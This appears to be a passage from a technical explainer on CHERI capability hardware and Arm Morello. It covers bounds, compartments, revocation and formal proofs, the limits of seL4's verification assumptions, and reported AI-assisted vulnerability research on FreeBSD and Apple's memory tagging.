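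The format resembles scientific notation, with a few significant digits and an exponent. For example, suppose it had ten binary digits for an object's length, enough to count to 1,023. It could describe an object of 1,000 bytes exactly. For an object of 1,000,000 bytes, it would have to count in 1,024-byte steps. The shortest length that covers the object is 977 steps, or 1,000,448 bytes, so the bounds would extend 448 bytes too far. The real format is more complicated, but it also loses precision as objects grow.

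`malloc` makes up for this by leaving the extra bytes empty and starting large objects at suitable addresses. A program can then access the padding but not the next object, although this wastes some memory.

Compression also limits how far a program can move a capability's address outside the bounds. C programs often move a pointer slightly out of range and back again, so CHERI allows this. If the address moves too far for the processor to reconstruct the bounds, the processor clears the tag.

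### Four attempts on a 64-byte buffer

Suppose K copies the title of each document into a 64-byte buffer at addresses 8,192 to 8,255, and the signing key starts at address 8,256. `malloc` returned K a capability, `p`, with the address 8,192, bounds that cover exactly these 64 bytes, and permission to read and write.

K makes a legal read of the last byte of the buffer, at position 63. The processor adds 63 to the address and gets 8,255. It checks that `p` has its tag, is not sealed, permits reading and has bounds that include this byte. The memory management unit then translates the address and checks the page's permissions, as on any other machine, and K receives the byte.

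**A read one byte past the end.** K reads position 64, the first byte of the key. An ordinary processor would allow this because the key is in the same page. A CHERI processor finds that address 8,256 is outside the bounds and raises an exception, as it would for an address missing from the page tables. K may hold a pointer to 8,256, as many C programs use such a pointer to mark where a loop should stop. The processor raises the exception only if K tries to read or write through the pointer.

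An attacker gets K to execute an instruction that would extend the bounds of `p` by 32 bytes to include the key. Morello carries out the instruction but clears the tag on the result, so K gets 128 bits of plain data. If K then tries to read memory using this data as a capability, the processor raises an exception. Changing the bounds with an ordinary write to memory fails in the same way, because the write clears the tag.

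The attacker knows that the key is at address 8,256 and gets K to use that integer as a pointer. The integer has no tag, so the processor raises an exception. The same happens if K uses the integer 8,200, even though `p` covers that address, or an exact copy of the 128 bits of `p` that K has written as ordinary data. Two Microsoft researchers, Joly and Amar (2021), conclude in their talk *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* that finding out where a program keeps its stack or libraries no longer helps an attacker. Hiding this layout is a standard defence on conventional systems.

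K gets this protection only if its developers recompile it so that every pointer is a capability. Older programs can run unchanged with ordinary addresses, which the processor checks against one default capability for the whole program. The *CHERI C/C++ Programming Guide* warns of "little or no memory protection" in hybrid code, which mixes the two kinds of pointer.

The protection is also only as precise as the bounds that software sets. If the title and the key were two fields of one structure, `malloc` would return one capability for both, and a title that was too long could overwrite the key. A compiler option sets narrower bounds for each field, but it would break some programs that calculate a structure's address from the address of one of its fields. Joly and Amar found a larger gap in a JavaScript engine they tested on CHERI. The engine's own memory allocator did not yet set bounds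 for each object, so every capability covered 16 kilobytes and the engine's objects had no protection from their neighbours.

### Compartments inside one program

Suppose K uses a parser, a large library that reads the formats of incoming documents. Bounds make bugs in the parser harder to exploit, but an attacker who does take it over can access everything in K, including the key. To prevent this on a conventional system, a developer would have to move the parser into a separate process with its own page tables. Switching between processes is slow, so even web browsers, which use this method, have only a handful of compartments.

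A CHERI compartment consists of all the memory that its code can reach from the capabilities in its registers, directly or through other capabilities stored in that memory. It needs no page tables of its own. K's developer could start the parser with capabilities for its own code and working memory, and a read-only capability for the current document. As long as no chain of capabilities leads from these to the key, the parser cannot read the key, whatever code the attacker runs in it.

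A call from K to the parser might work as follows:

1. K jumps through a sealed entry capability to a small piece of trusted switching code.
2. The switching code saves K's registers and clears any that the parser should not see.
3. It gives the parser its own working memory and the capability for the document, and jumps to the parser's entry point.
4. The parser returns through another sealed capability, which it cannot use to read K's memory, and the switching code restores K's registers.

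None of these steps requires the kernel. Grisenthwaite and colleagues report that, in prototypes, this reduced the overhead of switching by orders of magnitude compared with switching between processes. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) adds that, in the simplest case, creating a compartment has no more overhead than one call to `malloc`.

Sharing data between compartments is riskier. If K passes the parser a structure with a pointer to K's settings, and the settings contain a pointer to the key, the parser can follow both to the key. This is the same mistake as the careless capability in the signing device, but it is harder to spot because the capabilities are scattered through the program's data instead of listed in a table. Microsoft gives the example of a one-line function that joins two linked lists. If the lists belong to different compartments, that line may give untrusted code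 access to trusted data, or make trusted code follow a pointer that an attacker chose.

The evidence for compartments is weaker than the evidence for bounds. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that CHERI successfully counters memory corruption but that attackers can bypass the compartments these two operating systems currently provide. In *CHERI* (Watson, Chisnall and colleagues, 2024), the project's leaders acknowledge that compartments face a harder test because they must withstand malicious programmers, not just imperfect ones. Grisenthwaite and colleagues consider it an open question whether fine-grained compartments will work in large commercial software.

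### Memory that a program has given back

Bounds do not stop a program from using an old pointer to memory that has since been reused. Suppose K frees the title buffer but keeps a copy of `p` by mistake, and `malloc` then uses the same 64 bytes for a copy of the key. The old capability still has its tag, bounds and permissions, so every check succeeds and K can read the key through a pointer meant for titles. Programmers call this error "use after free". Protection against it is called temporal safety, as distinct from the spatial safety that bounds provide.

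CHERI has no counterpart to seL4's record of which capabilities derive from which, and copies of `p` may be anywhere in K's memory. CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system for CHERI, therefore searches for them:

1. When K frees the buffer, the allocator marks it as free but puts it in quarantine instead of reusing it.
2. Once the quarantine has grown to a certain size, the kernel goes through K's memory and registers. The tags identify exactly which blocks contain capabilities.
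3. If a capability's bounds lie in quarantined memory, the kernel clears its tag.
4. The allocator can now reuse the memory, because no valid capability for the old buffer remains.

Monotonicity makes the search reliable because any capability derived from `p` must have bounds within the old buffer. The kernel can therefore check a capability's bounds to identify the buffer it came from.

A simple version of this sweep would stop the program for several seconds at a time, according to Microsoft. But about 80% of the memory that programs allocate is text, images and other data without pointers, so the kernel can skip pages that have never held a capability. CheriBSD's current method, Cornucopia Reloaded, also lets the program continue during the sweep. If the program loads a capability from a page the kernel has not yet checked, the hardware interrupts it so the kernel can check that page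 first.

Until the sweep, K can still use `p`, but only to reach the old buffer, not a new object. The quarantine also increases memory use. CheriBSD revokes capabilities only for memory that ordinary programs get from `malloc` and similar functions. Li and colleagues note that its kernel has no revocation, because kernels allocate and free memory so often that sweeps might be too slow. Revocation also doesn't cover the stack, where functions keep their local variables, because programs reuse it at almost every function call.

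To show how an attacker can exploit such a gap, Joly and Amar deliberately added a stack error to a JavaScript engine on CheriBSD. They used it to copy valid capabilities from one place to another until the engine ran a command of their choice. They never forged a capability, so provenance and monotonicity did not prevent the attack.

A newer design, PICASSO, avoids the quarantine by storing an identifier in each capability. A table holds one bit for each identifier, and the hardware checks that bit at every access. When K frees the buffer, the allocator changes its identifier's bit, and all copies of `p` stop working immediately. A sweep is necessary only when the supply of about two million identifiers runs out. One benchmark that allocates memory very often took 38% longer and used about 80% more memory.

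*FRESCO* (Gülmez, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to the stack. If a function's local variables might remain reachable after it returns, each call to it gets its own identifier, which becomes invalid on return. Running times increased by about 4% on a standard set of benchmarks and by 10 to 14% for two database systems. The design exists only in an emulator and on a reconfigurable chip, so its speed in a commercial processor is still unknown.

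### The Morello processor

Arm announced Morello in 2019 as an experiment to test whether CHERI suited mass-market processors, and the first boards shipped in January 2022. Morello is based on the Neoverse N1, which cloud providers use in their servers, and has four cores running at 2.5 gigahertz. The fastest earlier CHERI processor ran at 50 megahertz and was comparable in design to a chip from the mid-1990s. Arm never sold Morello as a product. About 450 boards had gone to around 50 institutions when Grisenthwaite and colleagues described Morello.

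The boards made it possible to test CHERI with a full set of everyday software. Watson and colleagues report that release 23.11 of CheriBSD included about 10,000 packages in which every pointer is a capability, among them a graphical desktop, a web server and a database. The packages vary in quality, and for some, little is known except that they compile. The University of Cambridge's CHERI Research Centre runs its website on a Morello machine, using a web server divided into compartments.

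The lowest measured slowdown is 5.7%, for part of the SPECint 2006 benchmarks. Watson and colleagues measured it on reconfigurable chips running a retuned version of Morello, not on the boards themselves. They also changed how the compiled code made calls, because the original design stalled on some jumps while it worked out the new bounds. The figure covers only spatial safety and excludes any slowdown from revocation.

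For a more mature processor, the same team estimated a slowdown of 1.82 to 2.98%. They got this range by running programs with 128-bit pointers on an ordinary Neoverse N1, which measures the slowdown from larger pointers but not from the checks. Larger pointers cause most of the slowdown because fewer of them fit into the caches, so programs that use many pointers suffer most. The effect is worse on Morello because Arm did not widen the chip's connections to memory and moving a capability takes extra cycles. Codasip, which designed a CHERI processor from scratch, puts that processor's overall slowdown at less than 5%. That would be just low enough by Microsoft's rule of thumb, which is that security features rarely become widespread if they reduce performance by more than 5%.

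### How many past flaws CHERI would have stopped

Microsoft's security team reviewed all the memory-safety flaws reported to it in 2019 and concluded that CHERI, combined with other measures, would have stopped at least two thirds of them (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020, *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*). According to *Mon CHÉRI*, CHERI's default configuration would have stopped 31% of the flaws, partial temporal safety through revocation another 24%, and protection against the use of uninitialized memory another 12%, for a total of 67%.

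Microsoft's later article starts from 43% instead of 31%. The higher figure probably already includes the 12% for unfilled memory, since compilers and allocators can prevent those errors by writing zeros first. All these percentages are shares of memory-safety flaws. If such flaws make up about 70% of the total, CHERI with both additions would have stopped a little under half of all Microsoft's flaws.

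Operating-system kernels show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues examined 439 flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels and judged that CHERI would block 61% with revocation and 35% without it. The lower figure applies to CheriBSD's kernel today. The flaws that CHERI would not block include logic errors and failures to release resources. For a subset of flaws in device drivers, they also compared CHERI with Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. Rust would have blocked 84% of these and CHERI 70%, but Rust requires programmers to rewrite the code.

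Estimates like these depend on what counts as stopping a flaw. When CHERI detects an error, the program usually crashes, so an attacker who could have taken over a machine may still be able to shut it down.

### A FreeBSD flaw on a CHERI system

A test in April 2026 had this result. *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* (Davis, 2026) describes a flaw in FreeBSD's kernel that let an attacker take control of a machine over a network. An AI system had discovered the flaw, and Anthropic's model Claude had written an exploit for it. CheriBSD contains the same code, so a researcher at Cambridge studied the published exploits and wrote a program that carries out their first step, writing past the end of a buffer on the kernel's stack.

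On CheriBSD, the processor detected the write as a bounds violation before it could corrupt any memory. The kernel stopped and the machine rebooted. Davis, who works on CheriBSD, calculates that this would lower the flaw's severity from "critical" to "high". He suggests that a compartment around the faulty code might one day let it fail without stopping the whole kernel.

CheriBSD blocked the attack without any special defence against this flaw. But the flaw was a write past the end of a buffer, the kind of error that CHERI handles best. If it had been a use after free, the attack might have succeeded because the kernel lacked revocation.

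### How memory tagging differs

Apple's newest phones and laptops have a different defence against memory errors. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a system built on memory tagging, which Arm introduced in 2019. These tags have a different purpose from CHERI's validity tags. Each 16-byte block of memory has a tag, which is a secret number from 0 to 15, and a pointer to the block holds a copy in its unused bits. The processor allows an access only if the two numbers match.

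In the earlier example, the allocator might give the title buffer the number 5 and the key the number 9. Reading position 64 through `p` would fail, because `p` carries the number 5. When K frees the buffer, the allocator gives it a new number, so old pointers usually stop working immediately, without a sweep. Pointers also stay the same size, so most existing software can run without changes.

The weakness is that a pointer is still just a number, so if an attacker can make K use the address of the key with a 9, the processor accepts it. A random guess is right one time in 16, and an attacker who finds a way to read the tag does not have to guess. Apple therefore added extensive protection to keep the tags secret, and its allocators separate different types of data. Apple's internal attack team could not rebuild any of the earlier spyware attacks it tried against the new system, although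 the company acknowledged that the system would not stop a few kinds of error.

In May 2026, the security company Calif announced the first public attack on a Mac's kernel that worked despite this protection. The attack started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a machine with Apple's M5 chip. A team member found the flaws on April 25, and the attack worked by May 1. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and develop the attack, while human experts contributed most to getting past Apple's defences.

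*Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026), the team's account of the flaws, appeared in July after Apple had fixed them. One flaw caused the kernel to use an attacker-influenced number as a pointer. The other revealed old contents of the kernel's memory.

A CHERI processor should stop the first flaw, because a number has no validity tag and nothing an attacker learns can give it one. This conclusion comes from CHERI's rules, not from a test. CHERI alone would not stop the second flaw, because a program can read old data without leaving a capability's bounds. The attacker might still learn passwords or keys this way, but could not use leaked addresses to forge pointers. Nor would CHERI stop a related kind of error, in which a program confuses two valid pointers to different types of object.

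Microsoft's researchers have considered combining CHERI with memory tagging. CHERI would prevent programs from forging pointers or changing the tag numbers inside them, so those numbers would no longer have to be secret. Memory tagging would make pointers to a block of memory fail as soon as the program frees it, which CHERI's sweeps cannot do.

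## What has been proved about CHERI and Arm Morello

CHERI prevents the parser from reaching K's signing key only if three claims are true. The instruction set must not allow any sequence of instructions to give the parser a capability it should not have. The chip must carry out those instructions as the specification describes. K's software must not give the parser a capability that leads to the key. A proof of one claim is no evidence for the others, though people often confuse them. Researchers have proved the claim about the instruction set for Morello, and much of the claim about the chip for smaller processors. Proofs about software that uses CHERI have barely begun.

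### What a program can reach

The theorem about Morello concerns reachable capabilities, meaning all those a program could obtain by any sequence of instructions while it stays in control. Write R(*s*) for the set of capabilities reachable in state *s*. It is the smallest set that follows these rules:

- Every valid capability in an ordinary register belongs to R(*s*). One in a privileged register belongs only if R(*s*) also contains the permission to use such registers.
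- If a capability in R(*s*) allows the program to load other capabilities, every valid capability stored within its bounds also belongs.
- If an unsealed capability belongs, so does every version of it with narrower bounds or fewer permissions, and so does a sealed entry capability made from it.
- If R(*s*) contains the authority to seal or unseal capabilities of some object type, the results of using that authority on other members belong too.

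The theorem is called reachable capability monotonicity. If *s* →* *s*′ means that some number of instructions leads from *s* to *s*′, it is:

if *s* →* *s*′ with no exception and no call into another compartment, then R(*s*′) ⊆ R(*s*)

While a program remains in control, it cannot add to the set of capabilities it can reach. If R(*s*) contains no capability for the key when the parser starts, an attacker cannot make the parser add one.

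The guarantee lasts until an exception occurs or the parser calls another compartment through a sealed capability. On an exception, such as an interrupt or a request to the kernel, the processor jumps to a handler with its own capabilities. A called compartment may likewise reach memory that the parser could not. Once the parser runs again, the theorem applies from the new state. If K has meanwhile left a capability for the key in the parser's memory, the theorem is still true but no longer rules out the parser reaching the key.

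A jump through a sealed capability does not end the guarantee if the program could already reach the unsealed version. Without this exception, the guarantee would end at almost every function return, because CHERI seals return addresses.

The theorem also requires the page tables to stay the same. Capabilities contain virtual addresses, so remapping a page to different physical memory changes what a capability gives access to without changing the capability itself. The theorem assumes that no external debugger is active and that system software has disabled two experimental Morello instructions that can put a valid tag on arbitrary data. The proof covers only a single core.

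### How the Morello proof works

Arm's specification of Morello has 62,000 lines and covers 409 instructions. Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture*, describe how they translated it automatically into Sail, a language for defining instruction sets, and from there into 210,000 lines of Isabelle. To avoid reasoning about all of this at once, they identified four properties that every single instruction of a CHERI processor should have:

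1. Any capability it writes to a register derives from capabilities already available to it, except during an exception or a call into another compartment.
2. Any capability it writes to memory derives from available capabilities, without exception.
3. It uses privileged registers only if the running code has permission to do so, although an exception may read the address of its handler.
4. It reads or writes memory only if an available capability has the right bounds and permissions.

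Monotonicity follows by induction on the number of instructions. If no single instruction can extend a program's reach, no sequence of instructions can. This part of the proof does not depend on the details of Morello, so it holds for any CHERI design whose instructions have the four properties.

The researchers then had to show that Morello's instructions have these properties. A tool generated about 37,000 lines of proof, and the team wrote another 8,600 by hand. Nobody has to trust the tool, because Isabelle checks its output. Arm was still changing the design and supplied a new version every week, but the team could usually rerun the tool without changing the handwritten proofs.

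The function that narrows a capability's bounds was the most difficult to verify. Because bounds are compressed, the processor sometimes has to round a requested range outwards, which risks extending the new bounds past the old ones.

The simplified ten-digit format from the previous section shows why this cannot happen. Suppose a capability covers addresses from 0 up to 1,000,448, a multiple of 1,024. A program requests about 500,000 bytes at the upper end, for which the format uses steps of 512. Rounding up cannot pass 1,000,448, because every multiple of 1,024 is also a multiple of 512. In general, a range never needs larger steps than the capability that contains it, so the old bounds are always multiples of the new step. For part of this argument, the team relied on an automatic solver whose answers Isabelle did not recheck.

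### Errors, effort and tests

The main proof took two people about 24 person-months, after 23 person-months of preparation. It uncovered several errors in Arm's specification:

- An instruction that fills a region of memory with zeros lacked capability checks, so a program could have erased memory for which it had no capability.
- The function that narrows bounds could change the leading digits of a bound.
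- Jump instructions could modify a sealed capability, which then became available to the exception handler.

Arm corrected them all. Without the proof, a chip could have followed the specification perfectly and still had these flaws.

The proof relies on a correct translation from Arm's language into Sail, which can't be verified mathematically because Arm's language has no independent mathematical definition. The team therefore tested the translation by generating an emulator from the Sail version and running it on Arm's internal suite of more than 25,000 tests. Excluding features that the specification does not fully cover, the emulator's pass rate was 98.1% of that of Arm's own simulator. None of the remaining differences affected monotonicity.

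A tool called Isla also generated new tests from the specification. It works through a short sequence of instructions with unknown starting values, picks one possible outcome and uses a solver to find starting values that lead to it. Random inputs are of little use on a CHERI processor, because most of them fail at the first capability check. Arm used Isla's tests before manufacturing the chip. They exposed more errors in the specification, including an instruction that could read the wrong register, and a couple of errors in one implementation of Morello.

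### Isolating one compartment

An earlier proof for a simpler design, CHERI-MIPS, goes further than monotonicity. In *Rigorous engineering for hardware security* (2020), Nienhuis, Joannou and colleagues proved both monotonicity and a theorem about isolating one compartment, in about three person-years. CHERI-MIPS is a research instruction set with about 180 instructions, uncompressed capabilities and a specification of roughly 7,000 lines.

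Let *A* be the set of virtual addresses that system software grants to the compartment. Suppose the compartment starts in a correctly prepared state *s*, runs any instructions it likes and then gives up control, which leads to state *s*′. The theorem guarantees that:

- mem(*s*′, *x*) = mem(*s*, *x*) for every physical location *x* to which no address in *A* gives write access;
- the processor continues either at an exception handler or at an entry point that the compartment was allowed to call;
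- all special capability registers keep their contents, apart from three that the compartment or an exception may change.

System software must prepare the state and check every usable capability in the compartment's registers and memory. None may extend beyond *A*, give access to privileged registers or authorize unsealing another compartment's capabilities. If K gave the parser a block of used memory without clearing it, a leftover capability for the key would violate these conditions. The kernel must also keep the parser's pages separate from K's, because the theorem does not protect the physical memory that *A* maps to.

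The design was fairly mature, but the proof still revealed security flaws. Some ordinary store instructions could write one byte past the permitted region. The work also led to the discovery of an attack on the CheriBSD operating system. On MIPS processors, the instruction after a jump, in what is called the delay slot, runs before the jump takes effect. A program could call another compartment and deliberately cause an error in the delay slot. The program's own error handler then received an unsealed capability for the other compartment's data. The designers fixed this by removing the delay slot from the call instruction.

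### From the instruction set to the chip

An instruction-set specification describes instructions executing one at a time, but a real processor works on several at once, and some wait for memory while others continue. Engineers describe this at the register-transfer level, which defines how the circuit's register values change with each clock cycle. Bauereiss and colleagues did not try to prove that Morello's circuit matches its specification, a task they called extremely challenging. Confidence that the Morello boards match the specification comes from testing.

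Researchers at Oxford started with a smaller processor, CHERI-Flute, which has a five-stage pipeline. In *End-to-End Formal Verification of a RISC-V Processor Extended with Capability Pointers*, Gao and Melham (2021) verified more than 80 of its instructions. They proved that each of these instructions completes successfully only if its capability checks pass, and that its result is then correct. They did not prove what the processor does after a failure, because an instruction can fail in more than a dozen ways and they had to translate the specification by hand. They also left out the cache, the memory and the branch predictor. The proofs exposed errors in rare cases that simulation had missed.

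The most complete result so far concerns CHERIoT-Ibex, a small 32-bit processor that Microsoft designed for embedded devices. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) built a tool that translates Sail into a hardware language, so that a checker can compare the circuit directly with the specification. They showed that if both start in the same state and receive the same inputs, the circuit makes the same sequence of memory requests as the specification for as long as it runs. The circuit sometimes clears a validity tag that the specification would keep, but this only makes it stricter.

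They found around 30 errors, four of which broke monotonicity. One was in the bounds check for loads and stores, which compared an address with the capability's upper bound minus the size of the access. If the upper bound was 0 and the access was 4 bytes long, the subtraction wrapped around to 4,294,967,292, so the check allowed accesses outside the bounds.

Another error occurred only when a program jumped outside its permitted code and an interrupt arrived before memory had responded to the request for the next instruction. The processor then saved the program's code capability with the new address without checking that the compressed bounds still decoded to the same range, so the bounds could change. The designers had assumed that an earlier step would always catch such a jump. A proof about the instruction set could not have revealed this error, because the specification does not model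 the processor waiting for memory.

A computer checked the individual properties, but the argument that combines them was written by hand. The researchers compared the circuit with their own modified version of the specification, and did not verify multiplication, division or debug mode. They also assumed that memory responds within ten clock cycles and returns only well-formed capabilities.

A group at RPTU Kaiserslautern-Landau in Germany avoids the specification altogether. Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *VeriCHERI*, check security properties directly on the circuit. Let protectedₜ(*x*) mean that, in clock cycle *t*, none of the capabilities available to the running task allows access to address *x*. In the form that Müller (2026), in *Verifying Secure Memory Compartmentalization in CHERI Processors at the RTL*, presents, monotonicity becomes:

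if protectedₜ(*x*), then protectedₜ₊₁(*x*) or the task gives up control

Other properties require that the task never reads or writes a protected address *x*. The checker does not fix the value of *x*, so one proof covers every address. The method can also detect timing leaks, which comparison with the specification cannot, and it found one in CHERIoT-Ibex.

### Larger cores and the RISC-V standard

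The Oxford researchers are now working on CVA6-CHERI, a larger core that can run full operating systems. According to *CVA6 CHERI Performance* (Woodruff, 2026), the core implements RV64Y, the 64-bit version of the CHERI extension that RISC-V International is standardising.

By March 2026, the proofs covered the register results of instructions that manipulate capabilities, ordinary arithmetic and jumps that do not cause exceptions. *COSMIC verification* (Ploix and van der Maas, 2026) lists control registers, the program counter, exceptions and memory as still to do. The proofs therefore did not yet cover the bounds check on a load or store, which is central to CHERI's protection. The proofs had already exposed five errors, one of which could give a capability the wrong bounds. OX-FV, a temporary Oxford laboratory planned for May to August 2026, took on full compliance with the specification,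 as well as proofs for multiplication and division.

Even a finished proof would show only that the core matches RV64Y. Someone would also have to prove monotonicity for RV64Y itself, because the theorems above cover Morello and CHERI-MIPS. The four properties from the Morello proof should make this easier. RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* includes a Sail model, which could be the starting point.

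### Proofs about software on CHERI

Even with proofs about the instruction set or the chip, K's developer could still put the title and the key under one capability. Ruling that out requires verifying K itself. So far, researchers have verified software for capability machines only on a small scale. *Formalizing, Verifying and Applying ISA Security Guarantees as Universal Contracts* (2023) proves a safety property for a small model machine with capabilities, then uses that property to verify programs for the machine.

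In her dissertation, Rosemeyer (2025) proved safety properties of the code that unseals capabilities in an operating system for CHERIoT-Ibex, a real processor design. She checked the compiled machine code as it runs on a model of the circuit, so the result covers software and circuit together. The proof applies to one small but critical part of the operating system.

### How these theorems differ from seL4's

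The Morello theorem covers what instructions can do, whatever software uses them, while seL4's theorems cover what one kernel does, assuming the hardware is correct. Monotonicity would still hold on Morello even if a badly written kernel gave every program a capability for all of memory. If a processor ignored its page tables, the seL4 proofs would still be valid, but they would not apply to that machine.

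Both kinds of theorem set an upper limit on a program's authority. On seL4, the limit is the designer's policy *P*, and a program may gain any right that *P* allows. On Morello, the limit is whatever the program could reach when it started. seL4's limit holds across calls to the kernel, because the proof covers the kernel's code. Morello's guarantee stops at each call to the kernel, because the theorem assumes nothing about the code that takes over. But Morello's guarantee can apply to a parser inside K, where seL4 enforces no boundary.

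A system with both a verified kernel and CHERI could use the kernel proof to cover the exceptions at which CHERI's guarantee stops. Woodruff reports that a CHERI version of seL4 runs on CVA6-CHERI. This version is not among seL4's verified configurations, and a proof for it would have to account for the capabilities that programs hold in registers and memory, outside the kernel's tables.

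## What the proofs assume about hardware and the physical world

In the signing device, N controls the network card, and the integrity theorem protects the key from N only if the card cannot write to memory by itself. Most network cards can do this, so an attacker who took over N could have the card overwrite the frame that holds the key, without N making a kernel call that the policy forbids.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists this condition and the others on which the theorems depend. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, compare such lists to the fine print of an insurance policy, because a proof is of little help to people who never check whether its assumptions hold for their machine.

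### Kernel code that the proofs leave out

The kernel contains about 340 lines of handwritten assembly on Arm, and a similar amount on other processors. This code switches into and out of the kernel and operates some of the hardware directly. When N's turn ends, for example, the kernel has to save N's registers and load K's. If it failed to load one, K would continue with a value that N left there. At least two research groups have verified similar low-level code, so the developers think they could eventually stop assuming that the assembly is correct. The difficulty is fitting such proofs into one framework with the existing ones. Until then, people review the assembly by hand.

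Another 1,200 lines or so start the kernel. The proofs show that each kernel call preserves the invariants, such as the rule that objects never overlap, but the boot code has to make them true first. If it gave the Init Task a capability for memory that also held a page table, every later call could follow the specification and the system would still be insecure. The team verified an earlier version of the boot process, but only down to the executable specification, not the C code. Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality now proposes to simplify the process, according to the seL4 Foundation. A separate program would work out which memory and devices the machine has and give the kernel a list. This would make the kernel's starting state easier to specify, but the list would still have to be correct.

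The proofs also leave out the temporary copies that processors keep, and assume that the kernel manages them correctly. Caches hold copies of recently used memory, and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) holds copies of recently used page table entries. When the kernel takes a page away from N, it must also remove N's entry for that page from the TLB, or N can continue to use the page.

*seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) describes a fault on some Arm chips in which the kernel cleared memory for reuse but left the zeros in the cache. A program that bypassed the cache could still read the old contents. The proofs could not reveal this fault because they do not model a cache whose contents differ from main memory.

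Even a correct kernel can fail if the processor does not execute its instructions correctly. In June 2026, Arm published a flaw in how its processors discard TLB entries. Trusted Firmware's *Advisory TFV-17 (CVE-2025-10263)* lists 21 affected core designs, including the Neoverse N1, on which Arm based Morello. NVD's *CVE-2026-53354* explains that the processor removes the entry correctly but may signal completion before a write that used the entry reaches memory. The kernel may then reuse the page before the write arrives. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-10263* (2026), a program may therefore be able to write to memory that belongs to more privileged software.

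Arm recommends that software issue the command twice. AMD's *ARM® CPU Vulnerability* describes the command and the write as coming from different cores. Verified versions of seL4 run on one core, so they are probably not exposed.

### The kernel's own use of virtual memory

The proofs fully cover how the kernel uses page tables to separate programs. But the kernel's own code also runs with address translation on, and the developers consider their argument about this weaker than the rest.

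Suppose the kernel writes 7 to a virtual address and then reads the same address. In the proofs, the read returns 7. On a real machine, it does so only if the address still maps to the same physical location and the kernel has not overwritten that location through another virtual address in the meantime. The kernel could in principle break the first condition itself, because it edits page tables.

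The team worked out which conditions make memory behave normally while the kernel runs, and proved that the kernel meets them. A proof from first principles would instead model the translation of every address the kernel uses. Isabelle checked the team's proofs but could not check that the list of conditions was complete, so it would not have caught an omission. The developers therefore ask readers to trust that the list is complete, although they add that most verification projects would not count this as an assumption.

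### Devices that write to memory

A network card with direct memory access (DMA) gets an address from its driver and copies incoming packets there. The memory management unit checks only the processor core's memory accesses, so the page tables do not restrict the card. If an attacker in N gives the card the physical address of F, the next packet overwrites the signing key. If the attacker gives it the address of a page table instead, the attacker could take over the whole machine. CHERI's checks also take place in the core, so they would not stop the card.

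The designer could choose a card without DMA or prove that its driver only supplies safe addresses. The other option is an IOMMU, a second translation unit that sits between devices and memory and blocks a device from using any address not listed in the IOMMU's own tables. If the card's table lists only N's packet buffers, the card cannot access F even if an attacker supplies F's address. Heiser describes how LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, uses an IOMMU to run unmodified Linux drivers. Each driver has its own virtual machine, and neither the driver nor its device can reach the rest of the system.

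With an IOMMU, the designer no longer has to trust the driver, but must trust the IOMMU and the software that fills in its tables. The proofs do not yet help much with this. Open Secura's older copy of the documentation excludes Intel's IOMMU from the x86 proof, and Heiser's group is still working on a clean model of IOMMU support.

Even without DMA, a driver on some architectures can halt the entire system by writing to a device register that is meant to be read-only. The seL4 developers advise verifying such a driver, or placing a small verified component in front of the device to check each access.

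### Faults in the physical machine

Finally, the proofs assume that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts within its rated operating conditions, and that nobody has tampered with it. As the previous section described, proofs that a chip's design matches its instruction set exist only for small processors.

A formal model of hardware can also differ from the manufacturer's specification. Arm's manual marks the results of some instructions as "unknown", meaning that they can vary from one moment to the next. Murray and van Oorschot found that a formal model of Arm, which other researchers had used to prove isolation between programs, treats each unknown result as a fixed value. They thought this was unlikely to affect the isolation proof, but noticing it requires carefully reading about 7,000 lines of definitions.

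Other failures have physical causes. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and if that bit belongs to a page table entry, the entry may point to another program's frame. Error-correcting memory can repair a single flipped bit, but no proof about software can prevent one. A processor that runs too fast or too hot may also calculate incorrectly, and an attacker with physical access can cause such errors deliberately, for example with radiation. Heiser says that in these cases "all bets are off".

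Attackers can also flip bits using software alone. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and repeatedly accessing one row of cells can drain the charge from neighbouring rows. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change memory it has no permission to write to. Researchers have used it on Intel servers to alter public keys in memory, so that the servers accepted messages not signed with the original key. They have also flipped bits on machines with modern AMD processors. Manufacturers added countermeasures to DDR4 memory chips, but attacks get past them on roughly a third of devices.

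In the signing device, N could flip a bit in F by repeatedly reading its own frames. F would then have changed while N was running, which the integrity theorem rules out. Murray and van Oorschot explain that this would not refute the theorem, because the theorem is about a model where a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. The attack shows that the real chip does not fit the model. The seL4 project acknowledges in its security policy that Rowhammer may violate this assumption, but calls the assumption "quite fundamental to the proofs", so the developers may have no way to remove it.

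CHERI has the same weakness. The processor clears a capability's tag when a program overwrites the capability with ordinary data, but a disturbed memory cell changes without being written to. A flipped bit could therefore widen a stored capability's bounds and leave its tag in place.

In seL4, capabilities for untyped memory determine which physical memory each program gets, so a designer using seL4 has one partial defence, which is to leave unused rows between N's memory and all other memory, including the kernel's. This works only if the designer knows how physical addresses map to rows, and manufacturers often keep that secret.

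Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) describes how researchers used a $10 microcontroller to tamper with a memory module and change the size it reports. The processor then used addresses beyond the module's real capacity, which led to cells that already had another address. On such a machine, seL4 could create two objects at different addresses that occupy the same cells. The invariant against overlapping objects would hold for the addresses but not for the memory itself.

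A factory could also add a hidden circuit to a chip, such as one that switches off the page table checks when it receives a secret value. The proofs about CHERIoT-Ibex would not detect this, because they cover the design, not the finished chip. Tests would probably miss it too, since they are unlikely to include the secret value.

### Changing where addresses lead

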